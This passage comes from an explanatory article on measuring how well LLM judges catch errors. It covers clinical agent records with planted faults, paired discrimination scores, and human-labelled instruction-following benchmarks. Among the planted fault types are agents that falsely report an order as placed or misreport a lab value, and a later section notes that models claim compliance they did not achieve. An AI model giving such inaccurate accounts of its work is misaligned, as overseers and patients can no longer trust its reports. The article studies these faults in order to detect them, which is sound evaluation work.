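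Using a program to confirm the fault, where the constraint allows it, avoids this problem. So does having a person read the rewrite without seeing its intended label. In the example configuration in RAND's guide, GPT-4o mini is the generator, the validator and the judge, so human review is the only check that doesn't depend on that model.

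## Planting one fault in a verified agent record

RAND's rewrites needed a second model or a person to confirm that the label had flipped. When the judge evaluates a structured record, code can confirm the labels instead. One program checks that the original record is correct, and another changes a single entry to make it incorrect, so neither label depends on whether a model followed an instruction.

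*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used this design to test judges of AI agents that work in patients' health records. The design borrows from mutation testing, in which programmers plant bugs in working software to see whether their tests catch them.

### A correct potassium order and its faulty copies

Most of the tasks come from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 300 physician-written tasks and the de-identified records of 100 patients. In one kind of task, the agent checks a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, orders 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium for every 0.1 that the level falls short. If the threshold is 3.5 and the level is 3.1, the right order is 40 mEq. The record of a run contains the agent's reasoning, each lookup or order request it sent, the system's responses and the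 final answer.

Ghafouri collected correct originals in four steps:

1. Two open models attempted 315 tasks twice each, for 1,260 runs. The 315 include 15 new medication tasks, because only three of the original 300 require a medication order.
2. The benchmark's own grader compared the agents' answers with reference answers and checked their orders against rules. It passed 587 runs.
3. A stricter program, the step checker, examined how the agent got there. It checked, for example, that the agent had the right patient, looked up the laboratory result before ordering, and reported only values that the system had returned. It rejected nine of the 587 runs. In each, the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified this.
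4. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri scripted a correct record from the benchmark's reference solution.

This produced 193 originals, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts. A program then made 416 copies, each with one fault. The examples below show what each fault would look like in the potassium record.

| Fault | Example | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The order carries another patient's number | 60 |
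| Wrong dose | 400 mEq, or 4 | 18 |
| Wrong unit | 40 mg | 60 |
| Result ignored | No order, despite the low level | 60 |
| Check skipped | The potassium lookup is missing; the order remains | 38 |
| Value misreported | The answer gives the level as 4.1 | 60 |
| False completion | The order is missing; the answer still reports it as placed | 60 |
| Wrong code | The order carries the code of a different drug | 60 |

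If the final answer mentioned the altered value, the program changed it there too. If the fault altered a lookup, the program sent the new request to a fresh copy of the system, so the response in the record was genuine. The program didn't need to do this for altered orders, because the test system acknowledges orders without saving them.

Finally, the program made 60 copies with harmless edits. Six open models judged all 669 records, one at a time, under eight combinations of instructions and visible information, for a total of 32,112 verdicts.

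### Paired discrimination

The simplest score for a judge is its detection rate, the share of faulty copies that it flags. But a judge can get a perfect detection rate by flagging everything. *Paired discrimination* corrects for this by comparing each faulty copy with its own original. It is the share of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, minus the share in which it flags only the original:

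Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ counts the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ counts those in which it flags only the original. Suppose three judges each read ten pairs:

| Judge | Flags both | Only the faulty copy | Only the original | Neither | Detection rate | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
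| Flags at random | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| Checks the record | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 0.7 |

Some judges flag correct records as faulty. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) planted single errors in the financial statements of 43 large American companies and asked models whether the figures were consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the correct statements as inconsistent.

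Pairs in which the judge flags both records cancel out, so Δ equals the detection rate minus the rate of false alarms on the matching originals. In the terms used earlier, it is 1 − *r* − *a*, where *r* is the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call this quantity Youden's index in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checkers. The earlier formula for the share of answers that a judge accepts can be rewritten as *a* + θ(1 − *r* − *a*). Therefore, if one model truly satisfies a constraint 10 points more often than another, on average a judge with an index of 0.75 will report a gap of 7.5 points, and a judge with an index of zero will report no gap.

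Δ doesn't show which way a judge errs. The strict and lenient judges from the first section have the same error rates, 18% and 2%, but in opposite directions, so both would score 0.80. A high Δ doesn't make a judge's warnings reliable either. Ghafouri calculates that if only 1% of records contained a fault, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses "paired discrimination" in a second sense, to mean the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed text lower, counting ties as half. On that scale, random guessing scores 0.5, and a yes-or-no judge with a Δ of 0.75 scores (1 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.88.

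### Faults the judge cannot see

The clinical judges did far better when they could see more of the record. These are averages over the six judges, which in each case had instructions to check every step:

| What the judge saw besides the task | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| + the agent's requests | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
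| + the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| + the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With a more general instruction, the judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the originals and couldn't tell the original from the faulty version in each pair. Detection rates alone would have made it look as if they had found around half of the faults.

About three-quarters of the faults left the final answer unchanged. For these faults, a judge that sees only the answer gets the same input for both records in a pair, so its Δ can differ from zero only by chance. The zero in the next column is more informative because those faults did change the answer. The judge still scored zero there because a potassium level of 4.1 looks as plausible as 3.1 when it can't look up the value.

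Detection rates can be misleading when the fault is invisible, as an earlier version of the design shows. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles refund requests, and planted six types of fault in the agent's records. Five judges gave 2,000 verdicts on a test set of 100 correct records and 300 faulty ones. Four of the fault types, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, don't change a single character of the reply to the customer.

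A judge with 14 billion parameters that was given only the request and the reply "detected" between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of those four types. Its Δ was zero on each type, and it gave the same verdict, confidence and explanation for both records in all 151 pairs where it had also judged the original. Its detection rates depended on the kind of reply. It flagged 13 of 17 correct replies that granted a full refund but none of 50 that referred certain other cases to a colleague, so a fault type had a high detection rate if the program had planted it mostly in refunds. When Mohammadi reran the prompt two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and Δ stayed at zero.

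The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct records. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its Δ on these faults was 0.69 instead of 1, so the instruction mattered as well as the information.

A tester therefore has to check, for each fault, whether the judge's input contains evidence of it. Panda found that 119 of 1,942 planted errors were in figures that the printed statements left out, and removed them from the scoring. Otherwise, missing them would have counted as the judges' mistakes. The information a judge needs also depends on the question. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a study of agents' activity logs, reports that models given only basic log data recognised failed runs almost perfectly but located the step that caused the failure at most 0.5% of the time.

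SEQUOR's judge has a similar blind spot, because it never sees the task.

### Which faults the judges missed

When shown the whole record, the clinical judges averaged a Δ of 0.75 over all faults. They did best on wrong patients, doses, units and codes (0.83 to 0.93) and worst on misreported values (0.45). Showing them the agent's reasoning lowered their Δ on misreported values by 0.18.

Some of those misses may be disagreements about what the question asks. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe" on faulty records. In nine, the judge had noticed that the reported value contradicted the health record but still called the run safe. The label was right, since code can guarantee that a fault is present, but it can't guarantee that the fault should change the verdict. A misreported number isn't always dangerous, and the study's own rules rate some planted faults as having no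 plausible effect on a patient.

In SEQUOR and SIT-Eval, judges made more false rejections than false acceptances, and wrong labels could explain part of that. Here, programs had checked the originals, and four of the six judges missed faulty copies at a higher rate than they wrongly flagged originals. The clear exception was GPT-oss-120B, the judge that SEQUOR uses, which missed 4% of the faults and flagged 14% of the originals. Because the tasks are very different, this is only weak evidence that the model is strict and that SEQUOR's 11.5% is not all label error.

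### Harmless edits and accidental clues

A judge might flag a faulty copy because the editing left a trace, without understanding the fault. To test for this, the program made 60 harmless edits, each of which reordered the fields of a request or added a trailing zero to a reported number, so that 3.1 became 3.10. The edited copies all passed the grader and the step checker. If judges had flagged them much more often than the originals, part of the Δ on real faults would have come from spotting edits. Ghafouri found little change in how often judges flagged them.

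A control like this only covers clues that harmless and harmful edits share. If the agent's reasoning includes "order 40 mEq" and the altered order is for 400, a judge could catch the mismatch without knowing the dosing rule. Reordering fields creates no such mismatch, so the control wouldn't show whether judges rely on it. In this study the mismatch can't have mattered much, because judges that didn't see the reasoning did just as well on the faults that left the answer unchanged.

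In Panda's accounts, stray decimals did help reveal planted errors. Changing a figure by a set percentage could produce $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. When the program left the altered figures unrounded, one model caught every planted error, with no false alarms. When the program rounded them to match the rest, the same model caught 79%. A suitable harmless edit would have added stray decimals to a figure without making it wrong.

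Mohammadi reports a similar side effect. In 75 of the faulty refund records, the agent refunds too much, but the reply still gives the correct amount because the program kept the original reply. A judge that reads the steps can notice the mismatch. When a real model ran the support desk, all 20 of its refund replies gave the amount it had refunded, so that clue would have been missing.

### What the checkers can certify

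An original counts as correct only in the respects that the programs check. Each of Ghafouri's two programs missed at least one kind of fault entirely. The benchmark's grader passed all 38 copies with a skipped check. The step checker caught 71% of the faults overall, but missed all 60 wrong codes and 70% of the wrong units. Together, the two programs rejected all 416 faulty copies, so an original is unlikely to have already contained a fault like the planted ones.

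The originals could still have other kinds of faults. An order that follows the dosing rule could be wrong for a patient with kidney failure, and a judge's correct objection to it would be counted as a false alarm. Judges flagged 95% of the copies with a skipped check, but their Δ on that fault was at most 0.74, so they must have flagged about a fifth or more of the matching originals, compared with 6% of all originals. Either something about those records caused false alarms, or the records had a weakness that neither program checks for.

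Rule-based checkers at least tend to make the error that is less harmful for a tester looking for originals, which is rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. On maths problems, according to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. Wrongly rejecting good records makes the pool smaller, and may also make it more uniform if unusual but correct records are the ones that fail.

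Adding rules to a checker can help it catch more planted faults, but it can also cause false alarms. Panda's checker, with 15 accounting rules, raised no false alarms but caught only 52.8% of the planted errors. With 30 rules it caught all of them but also flagged every correct statement, because some rules relied on figures that the data didn't include. Mohammadi's checker missed every fault of two of the six types. An added rule requiring steps to follow the scripted order caught all 50 faults of one of those types, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the checker had passed.

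Checkers also need testing, and planted faults are useful for that. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave the official checkers of several agent benchmarks a correct solution, an empty attempt and deliberately damaged solutions. They also removed individual checks from a checker to see whether any of the test solutions revealed that the check was missing. Even well-reviewed benchmarks can have faulty checkers. A year after experts had screened 500 coding tasks for SWE-bench Verified, 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong code.

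Two other limits come from how the clinical set was built. First, 32 of the 34 medication-order originals were scripted. A judge can't use style to tell an original from its faulty copy, since both are scripted, but a tidy script may make the fault easier to spot than in an agent's own run. This affects the study's most alarming result, that MedGemma 27B, the only judge with medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges caught all nine.

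The second is that the tester draws each record's single fault from a list and chooses how often each type appears. A judge's average score over eight types therefore depends on the list as much as on the judge. Even the wording of a planted fault can matter. One of Mohammadi's faults adds an invented promise to the reply, using one of four fixed sentences. The step-checking judge caught the promise of a voucher 8 times out of 8, but the other three promises only 1 time out of 42. If the list had contained only the voucher, the judge would have seemed perfect at catching invented promises. The mix of planted faults can also differ greatly from the faults agents actually make. In 60 runs by a real model, all 13 that failed the automatic checks had stopped too early, which is only one of the six planted types.

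### Damaging text instead of records

The same idea can supply labels for ordinary text. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) takes a good reference answer and damages it by rule: cutting off the end, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names, or repeating sentences as padding. The judge sees both versions and should prefer the reference. The one model tested, a small version of Qwen2.5, preferred the reference 83.5% of the time in Hindi but 66% in Swahili. The test used ten reference answers in each language.

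These labels require the reference to be good and every edit to make it worse. KC relies on the design of its edits to make the reference worse, but some edits may change nothing. For example, an edit that changes numbers has no effect on an answer without any, and the rule for removing names looks partly for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have. If the two versions are identical, the label is meaningless and the judge can only guess.

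Facts are hard to remove from prose. Fox and colleagues tried to delete single facts from doctors' notes to test whether judges notice omissions. When they aimed to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed a later check, mostly because the note still conveyed the fact elsewhere or no longer read naturally. A lookup in an agent's record is easier to remove because it is a separate entry that a program can delete cleanly.

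When the fault is a matter of meaning, a model usually has to write it and people have to check it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, used a model to plant faults such as shallow reasoning or unsupported claims in the records and reports of research agents. Two trained annotators read every pair and confirmed that the fault was in the altered version and not in the original, with a kappa of 0.86. They didn't try to establish that the originals were free of other faults. Their check is enough for comparing the two versions, which share any other flaws, but it doesn't justify labelling an original "satisfies" when a judge reads it alone.

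### Which everyday constraints allow this

The method works for a constraint if a program can confirm that the original satisfies it and can make an edit that is certain to break it. Many constraints on length, format and required words qualify:

| Constraint | Check on the original | Planted fault | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | Count the words | Add a ten-word sentence to a 95-word answer | Add the same sentence to an 85-word answer |
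| No word longer than nine letters | Measure each word | Change "plant food" to "fertilizer" | Change "plant food" to "compost" |
| End with "Thank you for asking" | Compare the last four words | Change it to "Thanks for asking" | Reword the sentence before it |
| Reply in JSON | Parse the reply | Delete a closing bracket | Add a line break between fields |

For these constraints, the method would fix two problems with SEQUOR's gold answers. The program would discard any "satisfying" answer that accidentally broke the constraint, so any remaining false rejections would be the judge's errors. The tester could also choose how bad each violation is, down to a single overlong word in a 200-word answer.

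Originals for such tests are easy to obtain. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes training answers that had to satisfy 37 types of constraint, including word limits, required keywords and fixed numbers of sections. Each type had its own checking program, and the developers kept an answer only if it passed every check that applied.

The program still has to match what the constraint means. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, a model wrote the code that checks whether an answer uses Markdown. The code required all three of a heading, a list and emphasised text, and human reviewers had to relax it to accept any one of them. The original code would have wrongly labelled an answer a violation if a planted fault had removed only its heading.

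Tone and tact don't qualify. *VerIF* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, lists style, tone and sentiment among the constraints that simple rules on words can't settle. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) excludes even the passive voice and metaphor from its list of constraints for code to check.

A tester who knows something that the judge doesn't can verify originals that they otherwise couldn't. The clinical grader could certify the originals because it had reference answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new patient. If a company's chatbot must never reveal a customer's account number, a tester can invent the number, search the original reply to make sure it isn't there, and insert it in the copy. The search can detect the number itself, but not a hint that lets someone work it out.

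When the constraint is tact, a program can produce only the violating half of a pair. It can add "you idiot" to a reply and correctly label the result "violates", but this isn't a very useful test because hardly any judge would miss it. A program can't certify that the original reply was tactful, or turn it into a slightly cold one that a judge might miss, so a person has to read both kinds of reply.

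## Ordinary model answers labelled by people

A tester who has to pay readers anyway, as with constraints on tact, can have them label ordinary model answers, in which every violation is one the model made without being told to. The labels then depend on the readers' judgment instead of on whether a model followed instructions to satisfy or violate the constraint, and the tester can't choose how many violations there will be.

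### 653 labels on a small model's answers

MCJudgeBench tests whether a judge can check each constraint in an instruction that contains several. Lee and colleagues took 141 English instructions from two older benchmarks and had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, answer them. Annotators then labelled each of the 653 constraints "yes", "partial" or "no". They used "partial" only where the answer clearly met only part of the constraint.

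One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The model wrote:

> Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree.

The first sentence avoids the letter "e", but the second uses it in "near", "lone" and "tree". The annotators marked the ban on "e" as "no" and the constraints on grammar and the number of sentences as "yes".

Three annotators independently labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.88. But that tenth holds only about 65 labels, and about ten of them would be "no" or "partial" if it resembles the rest of the set, so the kappa depends heavily on those few cases.

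Overall, the annotators gave 555 "yes" labels, 65 "no" and 33 "partial". Violations were rarest for the easiest instructions, where 6 of 131 constraints got a "no".

### Judges that barely beat "yes" every time

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, four of them both with and without reasoning. Besides accuracy they report *macro-F1*. The F1 score for a label is

F1 = 2 × (times the judge gave the label correctly) ÷ (times the judge gave it + times it was the gold label).

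Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 33 "partial" labels count as much as the 555 "yes" labels. A judge that always answered "yes" would have 85% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.31.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Constraints right, compared with always "yes" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 85.8% | +5 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 85.5% | +3 | 0.518 |
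| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 85.3% | +2 | 0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 84.8% | −1 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 83.6% | −9 | 0.569 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 82.8% | −14 | 0.637 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 82.2% | −18 | 0.585 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 82.1% | −19 | 0.607 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 80.9% | −27 | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 77.5% | −49 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 77.0% | −52 | 0.441 |

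The fourth column equals the number of "no" and "partial" labels the judge got right minus the number of "yes" labels it got wrong. Even for the most accurate judge, the difference was only five. Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, came within three constraints of that judge, and only macro-F1 shows a clear difference between them.

Lee and colleagues chart the results by label. F1 was high on "yes", lower on "no" and by far the lowest on "partial". Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the most even scores across labels of the judges they compared. Most judges called a partly satisfied constraint "yes" more often than "partial".

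Judges also marked satisfied constraints as violated. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made 147 errors, and its accuracy and macro-F1 imply that at least 75 of them were of this kind. That is at least 13% of the constraints that people had found satisfied. The prompt told judges to be strict, but this is still some evidence that SEQUOR's false rejection rates of 9% to 15% aren't all due to wrong labels.

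Small differences in the table mean little, because some judges can give different verdicts when run again on the same constraint. When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times with random sampling, GPT-5.2 with reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 14.7% of the constraints, Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning on 2.9%.

### IF-RewardBench: more answers, more violations

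*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger labelled set, with 842 instructions and 6,011 answers from 16 models. With about 5.4 constraints per instruction, it has roughly 32,000 labels, a quarter of them violations. Where the original benchmark included checking programs, these supplied the labels. Otherwise, two annotators from a group of 22 college students judged each answer separately. An inspector then reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the remaining answers.

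Violations are common in this set partly because of how Wen and colleagues selected the answers. To test whether judges can rank answers, they kept an answer only if it was better or worse than another answer to the same instruction. "Better" meant satisfying every constraint that the other satisfied and at least one more. In the first round of labelling, the two annotators agreed on 92% of constraints, with a kappa of 0.67. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 76%, which is what the annotators would get if each marked about 14% of constraints as violated. In the final set, 25.4% of constraints are marked as violated.

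Annotators also threw out pairs they found ambiguous, especially those in which both answers broke a constraint but the supposedly worse one broke it less badly.

Wen and colleagues give separate F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints. Every judge scored lower on violations, but F1 tends to be lower for the rarer label even when a judge is equally good at both, so error rates are more informative. They can be worked out roughly from the published scores. If *P* and *N* are the F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints, the share of all verdicts that are wrong is

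*E* = 2 / (2 + *P*/(1 − *P*) + *N*/(1 − *N*)),

and the violations that the judge caught make up (*E*/2) × *N*/(1 − *N*) of all labels. Dividing that by 0.254, the share of labels that are violations, gives the share of violations caught.

| Judge | F1, satisfied | F1, violated | Implied false rejection rate | Implied false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 5% | 32% |
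| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 5% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 8% | 46% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 6% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 6% | 76% |

The last two columns are approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated F1 for each instruction and then averaged the scores. Instructions with only one or two violations can lower the average F1 for violations, which would make the implied false acceptance rates too high. But this affects everyone in the table, and the models still did worse than the people, who were not the labellers. The judges' errors therefore fell mainly on violated constraints, the opposite of the pattern in SEQUOR and SIT-Eval.

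The judges did better on numbers and format than on style or on whether an answer suited a described situation. They also fell furthest behind people on those last two.

### Two studies from 2024

The judges in two earlier studies are now obsolete, but the studies are still useful because readers can tell from the published scores which kind of error the judges made.

Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, built a test called EvalJudge from real users' requests. Two small open models wrote the answers, which were checked against 982 constraints and satisfied 81.4% of them. Two pools of crowd workers and the researchers themselves labelled every constraint. The researchers then rechecked the 28.3% of constraints (about 278) where the crowd labels and the verdicts of GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo conflicted.

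Reviewing conflicts uses an expert's time efficiently, since agreed labels are more often right. But it can't correct a mistake that the crowd workers and both models share. The two models were also among the judges under test, so their judgments affected which labels an expert reviewed.

The two pools of crowd workers often disagreed (kappa 0.44). Measured against the final labels, one pool missed 22% of the violations and the other missed 38%. GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning about one constraint at a time, missed 37%. All three wrongly rejected only 5% to 7% of the satisfied constraints.

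Madmoni, Zait and colleagues (2024), in *The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, used meal plans, daily schedules and workouts with constraints that require arithmetic, such as a daily limit on calories. Gemini 1.0 Ultra wrote the answers, but people edited some of them to change whether the constraint was satisfied, so some violations are natural and others are planted. The set has 241 satisfied constraints and 164 violated ones.

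They report that most judges were more accurate on satisfied constraints, but they infer this from a difference in F1. That inference would be wrong for Llama 3 8B, which had a higher F1 on satisfied constraints (82%) than on violated ones (78%), but correctly judged only 77% of the satisfied constraints, compared with 86% of the violated ones.

Calculating accuracy on each label from the published scores gives a less uniform pattern. Without worked examples in the prompt, five of the eight judges were more accurate on satisfied constraints than on violated ones, and with two examples, all eight were. Madmoni and colleagues are therefore right about the direction for most judges, though how many depends on the prompt. Without examples, GPT-4o, the best judge, accepted 9 of the 164 violations and rejected 3 of the 241 satisfied constraints.

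### Do judges miss more natural violations?

Judges missed at most 2% of the violations that generators wrote deliberately in SEQUOR, but more than a third of those that occurred naturally in EvalJudge and IF-RewardBench. GLM-4.7 accepted 1.3% of the violations in SEQUOR, while its predecessor, GLM-4.6, accepted roughly 57% in IF-RewardBench. Improvement between the two versions is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

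However, the tests differ in more than the origin of the violations. SEQUOR's judges checked one constraint at a time, while IF-RewardBench's judges had to check an instruction's whole list at once. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. GPT-4.1 with reasoning had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and on violated constraints) of 82% when it checked constraints one at a time and 70% when it checked the whole list.

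RubricEval also tested two of SEQUOR's judges on natural answers. SEQUOR has equal numbers of satisfying and violating answers, so its overall accuracy is also its balanced accuracy.

| Judge | SEQUOR | RubricEval, easier part | RubricEval, harder part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 93.55% | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 91.5% | 89.9% | 63.9% |

Both judges did worse on RubricEval, but it contains only cases that other models had disagreed about. Pan and colleagues had four models check 20,685 constraints, a whole list at a time, and discarded every constraint on which all four agreed. The same models then checked the remaining constraints one at a time, and those they now agreed on became the easier part of RubricEval. Two other models checked the rest, and the constraints those two agreed on became the harder part.

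The 3,486 constraints that survived are 17% of the original pool. If GPT-oss-120B were right about 97% of the rest, its average over the whole pool would be about 95%, no worse than on SEQUOR. RubricEval's labels are also less certain than those for SEQUOR's requested violations, since people who checked 160 of RubricEval's labels agreed with 85% of them. RubricEval therefore shows that these judges do poorly on disputed natural cases, but not that they do worse on natural answers in general.

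Uncertain labels probably explain part of the gap in the other studies too. People missed 22% to 38% of the violations in EvalJudge and about a third in IF-RewardBench. They would miss far fewer if the violations were as obvious as answering in English when the constraint was to write in Dutch. Either natural violations are hard for anyone to spot, or some of the gold labels are debatable. Both would raise a judge's false acceptance rate, but the judge would be clearly wrong only in the first case.

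Judges very probably miss more natural violations than requested ones, because the gap is large and the best judges in IF-RewardBench still did worse than people. How many more is unclear, since none of these studies tested the same judge on both kinds of violation under the same constraints.

### What an order to disobey rarely produces

The answer about the pond and the fox nearly meets the constraint, avoiding "e" in 10 of its 13 words. A model told to use the letter would probably do so within the first few words.

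Partial compliance is a common kind of natural failure. If "partial" counts as a violation, as it would in a yes-or-no test, 33 of MCJudgeBench's 98 violations are partial. A judge that caught all 65 outright violations but accepted 20 of the partial ones would have a false acceptance rate of 20%. A test made only of outright violations would measure that rate as zero.

Models also make mistakes without detecting them. Ferraz and colleagues print four models' answers to a request for a Twitter post with no hashtags. All four include hashtags, and GPT-4-Turbo's is "#NoTagNeeded". That violation is easy to catch, but violations are harder to catch when the answer claims to comply, as when a meal plan promises 2,000 calories a day and then lists meals that add up to more. Madmoni and colleagues suggest that such claims may mislead judges, though they didn't test this. A model asked to break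 the limit may be less likely to claim that it complied.

In *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, Heo et al. (2025) tested methods for estimating how sure a model should be that it has followed an instruction. The methods performed worst when the errors were subtle.

Natural failures also depend on which model made them. MCJudgeBench's answers all come from one 4-billion-parameter model, and Wen and colleagues found that judges were worse at ranking answers from stronger models. A judge that passes a test built on a small model's mistakes may do less well on answers from the model a developer wants to check.

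### Sixty-five violations are not many

The best argument for deliberately writing answers that violate a constraint is that ordinary model answers contain few violations. If a judge accepts 13 of MCJudgeBench's 65 "no" constraints, its measured false acceptance rate is 20%, but the true rate could be from 12% to 31%. With 1,000 violating answers, as in SEQUOR, the range would be 18% to 23%.

The problem is worse for a developer who wants to know which kinds of violation a judge misses. MCJudgeBench sorts its constraints into eight types. If the violations were spread evenly, each type would have about nine, and a judge that missed two of nine could have a true miss rate between 6% and 55%. The type that covers required or forbidden words has 25 constraints, so at the average violation rate it would have two or three violations. To get 100 violations of each type, annotators would have to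 label more than 7,000 constraints.

Violations also come in clusters. One instruction asks for a game's age rating, followed by an explanation of at most 50 characters with no emotional attitude. The model gave only the rating. The annotators entered three "no" labels for that omission, because the answer had no explanation, no explanation within 50 characters and no unemotional explanation. A judge could reasonably treat a missing explanation as within the limit, and would then disagree with the second label.

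Having few "no" labels also makes label errors more damaging. If annotators wrongly marked "no" on just 2% of the satisfied constraints, about 11 of the 65 "no" labels would be wrong. A flawless judge would accept those 11 and so appear to have a false acceptance rate of 17%.

Testers can get more violations by using weaker models or harder instructions, but the answers are less like the ones they care about. They can also have several judges read a large pool of answers and send people only those that at least one judge flags. That saves labour, but it leaves out every violation that all the judges miss. Pan and colleagues found that 3.4% of their four models' unanimous verdicts were wrong on a set that people had labelled.

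Human labels are also expensive. Wen and colleagues spent about $15,000 on IF-RewardBench, while SEQUOR's 1,000 violating answers took 1,000 requests to a model. Even after a tester pays two readers and an inspector, a third reader might dispute some of the labels.

Natural answers are much better for measuring false rejections, because most of them satisfy their constraints. With MCJudgeBench's 555 satisfied constraints, a measured false rejection rate of 10% means a true rate between about 8% and 13%. SEQUOR's labels are also least certain for answers in which a model tried to obey the constraint. A tester with a limited budget could therefore take the satisfying half of a gold set from natural answers that people have read, and write only the violations to order.

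## Whether planted violations predict performance on real ones

Writing only the violations to order makes sense if a judge that catches them will also catch the ones that models commit by accident. A test made of planted violations could predict performance on accidental ones in two ways. It could rank judges correctly, so that the judge with the better score also catches more accidental violations. It could also measure a judge's error rate correctly, so that a judge that misses 2% of planted violations also misses 2% of accidental ones.

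A test on planted violations can rank judges correctly and still give the wrong error rates for natural ones. Suppose judge A misses 2% of planted violations and 20% of natural ones, while judge B misses 6% and 35%. The planted test correctly ranks A above B, but A will miss about 20 of every 100 natural violations, 10 times as many as the test suggests. The ranking is enough to choose among candidate judges, as SEQUOR did, but correcting a model's reported compliance rate requires accurate error rates.

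### Breaking class diagrams on purpose

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges with planted defects and with human annotation. The judges check domain class diagrams, which software designers draw to map the concepts in a system. A diagram for a clinic's booking system might have boxes, called classes, for patients, doctors and appointments. Each box lists attributes, such as an appointment's date, and lines between the boxes show relationships. Each judge reads the diagram and a written description of the system, then lists any defects it finds in the diagram.

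Two good designers can draw the same system differently, so there is no single correct diagram to compare with. It is easier to say what would make a decent diagram worse, so Delcourt and colleagues defined 11 *mutation operators*, each of which makes one damaging change. A program carries out five of them alone. The other six need a new element that looks realistic, so a language model invents it. The team applied every operator to 50 diagrams, 45 curated by experts and five simple ones of their own. After they dropped three combinations that didn't work, they had 547 faulty diagrams.

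Each operator also writes a short description of its defect, such as "the class Library is missing". A small language model compares that description with each issue on the judge's list. If any issue is close enough in meaning, the judge has "killed" the mutant. The *kill ratio* is the share of mutants killed. A judge can't get a high ratio just by calling every diagram flawed, since it has to name the defect.

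### Same order, different gaps

The team tested six judges, using three models with a brief prompt and a more detailed one for each. For the comparison with human judgment, the judges reviewed ten undamaged diagrams and raised 428 issues. Two annotators decided whether each issue was valid. They agreed on only 65% of the issues, and another annotator settled the disagreements and doubtful cases.

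| | Planted defects detected (kill ratio) | Issues on undamaged diagrams that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| gpt-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| Detailed prompt | 87.0% | 48.6% |
| Brief prompt | 77.7% | 26.9% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, and the detailed prompt does better on both, but the gaps differ greatly in size. In the planted test, gpt-5-mini trails gpt-5.3-codex by half a percentage point, or about five of the 1,094 faulty diagrams each model reviewed across the two prompts. On undamaged diagrams, the annotators found nearly two-thirds of gpt-5-mini's complaints unfounded, compared with just over a third of gpt-5.3-codex's. A developer who saw only the kill ratio could reasonably conclude that the two models perform equally well.

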